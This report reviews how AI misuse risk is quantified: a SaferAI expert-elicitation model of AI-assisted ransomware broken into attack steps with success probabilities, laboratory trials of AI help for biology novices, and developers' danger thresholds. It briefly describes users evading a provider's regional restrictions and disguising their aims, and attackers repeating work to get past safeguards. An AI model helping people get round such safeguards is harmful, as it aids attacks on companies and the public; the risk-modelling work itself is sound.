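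Police elsewhere have brought smaller cases. In Japan, a 15-year-old faces charges over an attack that deleted more than 46,000 accounts at an anime company, allegedly with software developed using ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that Australian police say a suspect got "coaching" and help writing code from a chatbot.

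These are allegations, and three cases are too few to show whether using AI makes arrest more or less likely. All three also come from places where police could reach the suspects. A thief who attacks foreign companies from a country that ignores arrest requests may face almost no risk of prison, and a ban or a blocked server may be the only penalty.

### How safety cases count extra effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. When the danger is misuse, a developer can estimate how many people would try, how much extra time and money they would need to get past the safeguards, how many would give up, and how quickly the developer would catch the others. Developers can measure part of the extra effort by paying testers to attack the safeguards and recording how long they take.

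Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and each would have a 10% chance of success without safeguards, so the developer expects ten successful attacks. If the safeguards make 80 of them give up on the model and don't affect the other 20, the expected number falls to two. But if 40 of the 80 switch to an open-weight model that gives them a 5% chance, they add another two. A safety case that covers only the developer's own model would include only two of these four attacks.

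The effect of extra work also depends on how often an attacker has to repeat it. Twenty hours at $62 an hour adds $1,240 to each attack's cost if the attacker must do the work every time. If the same work serves 100 attacks, it adds only $12.40 to each. Monitoring can push the added cost back toward $1,240, because a developer who notices the misuse can improve the safeguards and force the attacker to repeat the work.

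## Nine cyber risk models built from expert estimates

A developer or government that knows what one attack costs still doesn't know how much harm all attackers together will do in a year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate that total for nine kinds of cyberattack. Their study, led by the research organization SaferAI, multiplies four factors:

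yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

This is the formula for expected harm, with the number of attempts split into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI could increase either. The researchers estimated each factor for attackers without AI, for attackers with the AI of late 2025, and for attackers with a hypothetical AI that solves every task on two hacking benchmarks. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

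### Ransomware without AI

In the study's most detailed scenario, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data that it threatens to publish, and then runs ransomware. It gets the ransomware from a larger criminal group, which takes about 20% of each ransom.

Nobody has counted such gangs, so the researchers estimated their number from a chain of assumptions. They started with 700 customers of ransomware suppliers and assumed that 200 were gangs of about ten people. They then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of the right size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten, with a range of one to 40.

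The researchers estimated the gang's yearly number of attempts in three ways. Its working hours would allow about 150, past victim counts and convictions suggested 350, and getting one paid ransom a month would take 400. They settled on 200. The estimates of 350 and 400 assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the researchers later put the success rate at 6.4%. At that rate, the two estimates would rise to about 550 and 625, so 200 may be too low.

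To get the 6.4%, the researchers divided the attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalog. They decided against full attack trees because there is too little data on specific networks and experts would have had to answer too many questions. The gang must complete every step in the table, and each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded.

| Step | What the gang must do | Probability without AI |
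|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get in through the flaw | 60% |
| Execution | Run its own programs | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Discovery | Find valuable systems and data | 85% |
| Lateral movement | Reach other machines | 65% |
| Collection | Gather the data | 90% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with infected machines | 90% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the data out | 85% |
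| Impact | Encrypt the files | 80% |

A successful attack does about $815,000 of harm, made up of $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure is based on the assumption that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% success rate, complete 128 attacks. At roughly $0.8 million each, these attacks do $102 million of harm a year.

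Each step has a large effect on the total. For example, the researchers thought the probability for execution could be from 20% to 90%. With every other value unchanged, the total would be $41 million at 20% and $184 million at 90%.

### From benchmark scores to risk

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers linked each uncertain factor to one of two benchmarks. BountyBench uses flaws that won bounties, and Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. Experts saw five tasks from each benchmark. For each task, they imagined an AI that could solve it and every easier one, and estimated how the linked factor would change if the gang had that AI.

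Some of the links are weak. The size of the ransom is linked to Cybench because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography, but the researchers concede that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark. Several experts also doubted that skill at hacking puzzles is much evidence of skill at negotiation.

Placing a real model on the scale is awkward too. The best BountyBench result available was the five flaws that Codex with o3 had found. In the study's difficulty ranking of 47 tasks, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the closest total below 113, so the study treats the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. In fact it had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. (The paper also gives two different ranks, 13 and 16, for the task that represents this level in the human experts'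 estimates. If 16 is correct, the study's own rule would have required a much easier task.)

### Nine experts and two rounds

The experts gave their estimates in a Delphi study, in which people answer separately, learn how the others reasoned and then revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) traces the method to RAND, an American research institute, in the 1950s.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In the first round, each expert gave a best guess for every factor and task, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, before making their second and final estimates. With five tasks for each of the ten factors, each expert had to make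 50 estimates per round. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by SaferAI, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

The experts' discussion raised factors that benchmark scores don't measure. Some experts argued that AI would not create many new gangs, because the hardest barriers to entry are not technical. LockBit, once the largest ransomware supplier, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang needs a reputation before victims believe its threats. Others thought that new gangs could do without a supplier by using old ransomware code that is freely available. The experts agreed that AI could save a gang much technical work, but some doubted that the gang would then attack more often, because it might not want the attention.

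The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. As the researchers acknowledge, part of the difference is probably because a probability can't go above 100%. If a step already works 60% of the time, its success rate can rise by two thirds at most, but an expert can predict ten times as many gangs.

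A few answers suggest that the task was too hard or too long. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as would be reasonable. The correlation was 0.38 on average but only 0.08 for one expert, whose ranges were about as narrow far from the average as close to it.

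### Combining the answers

The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to combine the estimates. They first turned each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. Each run of the simulation then picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values to get a yearly harm. The results of many runs showed how likely each level of harm was. Using one expert per run keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's answers together instead of mixing them with an optimist's.

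The simulation also handles lopsided ranges, which simple multiplication ignores. For quantities, the study uses a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of gangs is most likely ten but could be anywhere from one to 40, the average is 13.5. Attempts per gang, with a most likely value of 200 and a range of 75 to 500, average 229. Together these give about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from multiplying the most likely values. (The study treats its low and high values as 5th and 95th percentiles rather than absolute limits, so its own averages are slightly different.)

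### Where the estimates rose and fell

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in the scenario where an amateur diverts invoice payments, partly because AI can already write personalized emails and research their targets. The estimates were higher still for an AI that solved every benchmark task.

The number of attackers, the success rate and the damage each contributed most to the increase in some scenarios and little in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

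These results are weaker evidence than "seven of nine" suggests, because human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario involving small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. A human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

Estimated harm fell in only two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The reason given by the simulated experts was that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the experts narrowing their ranges. For example, a factor might have a baseline best guess of ten and a range of one to 40. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between five and 15, the average drops from 13.5 to ten, a fall of 26%. The researchers found that the model often narrowed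 ranges like this, so the two declines are poor evidence that AI would make these attackers less dangerous.

The human estimates have a similar problem with small differences. SaferAI's post reports that, without AI, privilege escalation was a bigger bottleneck than lateral movement, and that AI reversed the order. Yet the most likely baseline values are 70% for privilege escalation and 65% for lateral movement, which already makes lateral movement the harder step. Because the ranges are so wide, defenders can learn little from the reversal about where to spend their money.

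### How simulated experts differed from people

Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total harm they predicted was much smaller, in some cases less than a tenth as large. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, possibly because all five were versions of one model. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier ones.

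Even so, their 90% interval for total harm with the AI of late 2025 ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, about a 200-fold difference. The most likely value was $103 million. Its closeness to the $102 million baseline does not mean that AI made no difference, because the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the baseline is a product of best guesses.

Comparing the ransom figures is misleading for another reason. The baseline of $165,000 is an average that includes victims who pay nothing. The simulated experts' most likely figure with AI was $627,000, but their totals make sense only if this is the average among victims who pay. The baseline for those victims is $550,000, so the increase is 14% rather than nearly fourfold.

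Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts further by asking panels of models to predict an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, given other agents' scores (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI study). The two most advanced models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of this skill disappeared.

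They also repeated the SaferAI ransomware estimates with new panels, which agreed with the human experts on most quantities. One consistent gap came from an ambiguous question and closed when they reworded the question. The agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants cheap estimates, but it is not evidence that the nine experts were right. Guessing a benchmark score from similar scores is also much easier than guessing how many gangs will exist.

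### What happened to the attacker's costs

In the ransomware scenario, attacker cost appears directly only as a possible limit on the number of attempts, for which the researchers wrote "No limit". They reasoned that a gang spends only a few thousand dollars a month on equipment and software, and pays its ransomware supplier out of the ransoms. They limited attempts by labor instead, at about five working days per attempt.

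The study does contain enough figures for a rough cost estimate. It cites a 2021 figure of at least $100,000 a month, including wages, for running a ransomware group, though the researchers doubted how well this fits their gang. At $1.2 million a year, the costs would be:

| Result | Number a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | $6,000 |
| Successful attacks | 12.8 | $94,000 |
| Paid ransoms | 3.8 | about $310,000 |

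After the supplier's share, the gang keeps $440,000 of an average ransom and profits by about $490,000 a year. If AI halved the gang's costs, its annual profit would more than double, to $1.1 million. Higher profits would probably attract more gangs, but the model has no term for how attackers respond to profit. The experts had to allow for that response when they guessed the number of gangs and attempts.

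Working out the costs would also have been a way to check the baseline. The gang breaks even when the average paid ransom is about $390,000, but the study elsewhere describes these gangs as seeking about $100,000 on average. At that level the gang would lose nearly $900,000 a year, so either its costs are much lower than the 2021 figure or it collects much more from each victim.

Leaving out costs also limits the questions the model can be used to answer. For example, a government might want to know what would happen if monitoring by AI providers added $1,000 to the cost of each attempt. The study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, without bans or refusals, so answering this would require asking the experts again.

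### The argument for publishing uncertain numbers

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against using the exact figures for decisions. They think comparisons are more useful, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. Their main argument for publishing the numbers is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Without numbers, two people might both call the risk "high" without realizing that one expects 15 gangs and the other 60.

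SaferAI's post compares the work to WASH-1400, a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Critics attacked its probabilities, and the US nuclear regulator partially rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the disasters regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events.

A commenter on the post doubted that the comparison holds. If an attack becomes very profitable, the number of attempts may rise sharply, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more on security. The commenter thought experts would do better estimating total damage directly, because they could account for these reactions. Agreement on narrow questions might also hide the real uncertainty, which lies in how the organizers combine the answers.

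SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that experts who estimate a total may each be imagining a different scenario. It accepted that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static, and said it would like to try both approaches. The critic is probably right about the total, since the reactions of attackers and defenders could easily outweigh a few percentage points on one step. Narrow questions still help show why two experts disagree.

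### Checking against real attacks and newer models

The researchers made one rough check of their baseline. They scaled up their ten gangs' ransoms to cover all the attackers they thought were active, which gave about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis had counted $813 million in ransom payments for 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but this comparison tests only the baseline, not the effect of AI.

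SaferAI wrote in its post that it had not yet validated the models against real incident data but planned to. Lorenz and Fritz argue that nobody can score such estimates directly, because a single outcome is compatible with many underlying probabilities. That is true of one attack but less true of a yearly count. If the scenario predicts 128 successful attacks and investigators count 500, the prediction was wrong. Checking such a count is hard in practice because incident reports rarely give a gang's size, how it got in and whether it both stole and encrypted data. A forecast with a 200-fold range is also very hard to prove wrong.

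Known campaigns raise doubts about the estimated number of attempts. For a gang of ten using an AI that solved every benchmark task, the simulated experts' 95th percentile was only 712 attempts a year. The hacker NorForge found in 2026 used agents to attack more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks. Breaking into a website is much less work than holding a company to ransom, and this hacker was surely not typical. But the simulated experts had expected the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure to limit attackers, and neither seems to have limited this one.

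The study's picture of current AI is also out of date. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of those it attempted in 2025. The best BountyBench score the study used was 12.5%, from o3, and the researchers suspected that newer models would do better. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has written working browser exploits and completed the 32-step network attack. The hypothetical AI that solves every task is therefore probably closer to the strongest models of late 2026. In the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario, moving to that level raises the most likely yearly harm from $103 million to $196 million.

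The risk models can't reflect progress beyond that level, because a benchmark score can't rise above 100%. The critic of SaferAI's post also doubted that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores revealed much about its potential impact. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach, and said it was working on adding tests on simulated networks, records of how AI models behave during tests, and data on real incidents.

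## Biological attacks: cost estimates with almost no incidents to test them

The break-even formula assumes the attacker wants money. Someone who plans to spread a disease or a biological toxin usually wants to cause deaths or fear and expects no payoff that could cover the cost. Buldas and colleagues accepted that their attack trees fit terrorism poorly for much the same reason. Biological attacks are also so rare that analysts can't estimate a success rate from past cases, and a single successful attack could do more harm than thousands of thefts.

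In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. If the damage were exactly $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $3 billion a year, about 30 times the ransomware scenario's $102 million. But the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, which would put the expected harm anywhere from $50 million to $10 billion a year.

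### Who could complete an attempt

For attacks like these, it is more useful to ask how many people could complete an attempt than what payoff would justify one:

capable attackers = people with the motive × share with the money × share with the skill × share with the patience

Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to cause mass deaths. Half of them could pay for an attempt, one in 1,000 of those has the skill, and one in ten of those would keep going through months of failure. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.05. Making an attempt free with AI would only double that number, to 0.1, while using AI to make the skill ten times as common would raise it to 0.5.

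The few historical cases suggest that skill was scarcer than money. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with about 10,000 members in Japan, ran the most extensive biological weapons program known outside a government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on biological and chemical weapons and built substantial facilities for them. The head of the biological program had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Another senior member was a doctor.

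Between 1990 and 1993, the cult released tons of material in and around Tokyo without harming anyone, as far as investigators know. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the material and nearly drowned, but did not get sick. The cult kept trying after repeated failures. Because none of these releases succeeded, their cost per success can't be calculated.

The same cult killed at least 12 people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995, so it had the motive and the money to kill. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult. He said a trained person can follow a recipe for chemical weapons, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

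Bleek counts only one comparable case outside a government, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI blamed a single scientist at an army laboratory, who died before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, one expert carried out a deadly biological attack, which a rich cult had tried and failed to do.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, concludes that government programs also rarely achieved the expected results "whatever the magnitude of investment". In an interview summarized by George Mason University (2024), she argued that AI would not remove the expertise barrier, because new tools require new expertise.

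But these are only two cases, and Aum may have been unusually careless. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the work, and warns that later groups may do better.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest test of whether AI can supply the missing skill, an eight-week trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

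Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no technical instruction. The five tasks represented parts of the work of making a virus, but none involved a dangerous virus. Three tasks formed the core of the test.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The 95% interval is wide enough that AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Altogether, the novices spent about 2,500 hours in the laboratory for each person who completed the core tasks, not counting the cost of the laboratory and materials.

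The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. 69% of them kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair for the models of mid-2025, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling in novices' likelihood of completing a task.

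The study also produced some evidence about whether people would persist. Although the participants were paid, 25 of the 153 quit early or missed too many sessions. An attacker would have to work for longer, in secret and without pay.

Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the results before they were known. The table shows each group's median forecast for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

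| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Hong and colleagues, when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions. Only 17 took part, so the ranking is uncertain, but it gives some reason to doubt risk estimates that depend on specialists' judgment. After seeing the results, the forecasters who took a second survey lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

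Smaller laboratory trials add little evidence. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten, whose results suggested some uplift but which was too small to be conclusive.

### Planning is easier to help with

AI had looked far more useful in written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could benefit from such knowledge. In the study, 57 people solved biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

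Accuracy was still low, averaging 5% without AI and 17% with it, according to a critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*. Those rounded figures differ by a factor of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices used good advice poorly or asked for it badly.

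Reading and planning also take the least time and material to repeat. A novice can correct a written plan in minutes, whereas a failed experiment can waste days and materials. Saving a lot of effort on planning may therefore reduce the total effort only slightly.

Company trials also mostly cover planning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus using either Reflection's new model or the open-weight Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because both groups had AI, the trial could show only whether releasing another model would add to the danger, not how much AI helps compared with the internet.

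### Bad advice or clumsy hands

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the 2025 laboratory trial, which many readers took as evidence that AI can't replace hands-on skill. The reanalysis complicates that interpretation. Researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND read the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks for one core task, which began with choices a person could make entirely on a computer.

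The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked, although the original analysis had counted 56 as making the first choice correctly. If the 12 people who succeeded were all among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

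If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to assume that newer models would produce the same result.

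Another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), goes further and argues that causing harm may require only basic techniques. It estimates that people can learn these in days with supervision or weeks without it, while the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The 2025 trial offers some evidence against this argument, since only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks even with everything supplied. But the trial lasted eight weeks, which is short by the article's estimate that learning to carry out a whole procedure takes weeks to months.

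People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they could gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can recognize a bad answer. The head of Aum's program was closer to this group than to the undergraduates in Boston. No trial of comparable size has tested such people in a laboratory.

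Reports from AI companies do not provide the missing data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases. The users were scientists who had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but Anthropic was unsure what they were trying to do. The cases show that trained people sought help with worrying research, but can't be used to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack or how likely an attack is to succeed.

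### Why there is no numerical limit

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to turn AI companies' differing descriptions of dangerous ability into common limits based on expected harm. They proposed a measurable limit for hacking but concluded that the evidence on biology was too limited to set one.

Anterola and colleagues divided a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplied the stages' probabilities of success to get the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Making one stage certain to succeed multiplies that overall probability by 1/p, where p is the stage's original probability. If planning already works 80% of the time, perfect advice makes the whole attack only 1.25 times as likely to succeed. If a hands-on stage works 1% of the time, raising that to 10% makes the whole attack ten times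 as likely to succeed. The researchers judged that AI already helps a great deal with planning, but that its effect on a complete attack remains low and uncertain.

Some stages of an attack can be completed in more than one way, so multiplying one probability per stage can make the attack look harder than it is. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory automation and biological design software may also turn hands-on problems into ones that AI can solve, so the present barriers could weaken.

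The most basic evidence the researchers lack is a record of attacks. For hacking, analysts can use breach reports and tests on simulated networks to correct bad estimates. For sophisticated biological attacks, the researchers say, nobody has observed a usable rate of attempts, a success rate for the whole chain of steps, or the resulting harm.

They also found no biological test that covers a complete attack, leaves room for models to improve and is widely accepted by specialists. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering a complete attack, but outsiders can't repeat them. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. Without confidence intervals, we can't rule out that the differences between models are noise.

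Finally, there are no published expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage that use an explicit baseline and are accepted by several companies. The gap matters most for the hands-on stages, and none of the tests the researchers assessed measures delivery on its own. Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future limit, such as a doubling of the chance of success driven by the hands-on stages, but say it can't be applied until someone supplies the estimates.

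### What to do about thin evidence

One response is to be cautious anyway. If a single attack could kill 100,000 people, waiting for a record of attacks would mean waiting for the disaster the rules are supposed to prevent. The reassuring trial used models that are well over a year old, and it was too small to rule out a doubling even with those models. Some companies already reason this way. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that they were needed.

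The opposing argument is that a rule built on invented numbers only looks objective. Suppose a government banned any model that left the expected harm from large outbreaks above $1 billion a year. The forecasts for 2028 put that harm at $50 million at the 25th percentile and $10 billion at the 75th, so whether a model was banned would depend on which forecaster the government asked. Strict limits could also slow work on vaccines and treatments, because the same models help people develop them.

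This is a strong objection to a numerical limit but a weaker one to safeguards. A company can refuse to help with the most dangerous work without knowing whether the yearly risk is 0.005% or 1%, as long as the refusals don't block much legitimate research. Broad restrictions that would burden many biologists are harder to decide on, and better evidence for those decisions would be worth paying for.

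Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be a good start. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said that a fivefold gain from AI would raise their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, a trial as large as the first would very probably detect a fivefold gain, but it would need about 870 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

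## How much cost should count in setting danger thresholds

A developer can add safeguards without a precise estimate of the risk, but it still has to decide which models need them. Most developers use capability thresholds, which usually describe what a model can do but not what an attacker would pay to use it. There is a case for including the price, because the same attack will tempt more people at $50 than at $50,000.

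### What the current thresholds measure

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but newer versions of some of the documents they quoted were already available. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, has the same cyber threshold as the version they used. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a reworded threshold for novel weapons but still none for hacking. OpenAI has two documents in force, with closely matching thresholds: the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules and whose thresholds follow the earlier document's.

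| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | How cost enters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber Tier 2 | Remove bottlenecks that stop small organizations from scaling up attacks | Indirectly |
| OpenAI, cyber Tier 3 | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or run new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not at all |
| Google, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Indirectly, through the number of attempts |
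| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons | Through scarcity of skill |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers | Directly: at most about five times the human cost |
| Google, AI research | Replace any Google team that works on improving AI | Directly: at about the same total cost |

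OpenAI's Tier 2 comes closest to a cost threshold for attacks because it covers models that remove a bottleneck, which usually makes each attack cheaper, but its definition doesn't include a price. Under Tier 3, a model that uses $10 million of tokens per exploit counts the same as one that uses $10.

The two companies that include cost directly in their thresholds do so for AI research, where they would pay the bill themselves and can easily check it. They know much less about what an attacker would spend. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on a team that already has millions of dollars and lacks only specialists, of whom there may be a few hundred in the world, so cheaper tokens make little difference.

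Irregular describes Anthropic's policy as having a cyber threshold comparable to OpenAI's, but version 3.4 of the policy has no such threshold. An earlier version listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk without setting a threshold for them, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic does sort models into tiers for hacking in a separate framework, which it publishes to comply with California's law.

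The difference had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its High category, the equivalent of Tier 2, and added safeguards and a program for vetted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the 32-step network attack but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still chose to limit access to selected organizations.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains the most explicit cost threshold for hacking. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote it as sample text for developers and does not present it as a recommendation. In the August 2025 version, a model meets the threshold if it can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself at a cost comparable to or below that of hiring human experts. But the proposed test measures only whether the model succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical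 expert eight hours, not what its attempts cost. At $62 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time costs $496. If the expert always succeeds and the model succeeds half the time, the model is cheaper only when each attempt costs less than $248. The developer could easily record the cost of each attempt during the test.

### The $1 billion line in state law

According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk to cover risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI uses similar figures in its definition, while Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" in its policy for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, and handles the legal definition separately.

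Neither law's damage figure depends on what the attacker spent. The laws also leave much of the detail to the companies. Under SB 53, for example, the state can penalize a developer for failing to follow its own framework but not for failing to meet a limit that applies to all developers.

### Turning a model's ability into dollars

Anterola and colleagues used the $1 billion figure to compare the companies' cyber thresholds on a common scale. They listed ten kinds of attack and estimated the yearly harm AI would add to each:

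added harm = attempts without AI × extra share due to AI × probability of success × harm per success × release multiplier

The release multiplier adjusts for how easily attackers can access the model. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public API.

Ransomware against large companies is one of the ten. The researchers assumed that criminals make 50,000 attempts a year without AI, that half succeed, and that each success does $4 million of harm, which comes to $100 billion. They then assumed that Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of these would succeed:

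50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million × 1 = $12 billion a year

The total across all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion. The table shows how it changes with the way the developer releases the model.

| Release | Multiplier for this kind of ransomware | Harm added by it | Harm added by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
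| Public API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.009 | $0.11 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

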